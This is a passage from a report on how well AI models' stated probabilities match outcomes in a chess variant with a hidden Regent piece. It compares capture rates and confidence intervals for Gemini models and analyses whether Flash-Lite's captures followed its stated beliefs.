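| Gemini 3 Flash, 4,096-token limit | 7 of 24 (29.2%) | 14.9%–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 16,384-token limit | 4 of 10 (40.0%) | 16.8%–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 (50.0%) | 21.5%–78.5% |

The extreme result therefore comes from one small model, which a separate test, ConfidenceBench, had already ranked as the worst calibrated of 15. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the data can't rule out good calibration, since the interval includes an actual rate of 70%. Joshi argues that the token limit matters about as much as the choice of model, but with 10 and 24 captures, the difference between the two Gemini 3 Flash results could easily be due to chance.

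In the 62 cases, the capture was at least consistent with the belief, because taking a piece that is probably the Regent is a good way to win. Flash-Lite seems to have made most captures for other reasons. Among 91 captures for which it had named at least two candidate squares, the square it attacked was among them only 26% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, though it may have considered squares that it didn't list. A better test of whether it acted on its beliefs would be to count how often it captured its leading candidate when it could.

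In one game, Flash-Lite stated a 70% probability that the Regent was on one square and a 20% probability that it was on another, and gave a third square no probability. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the Regent.
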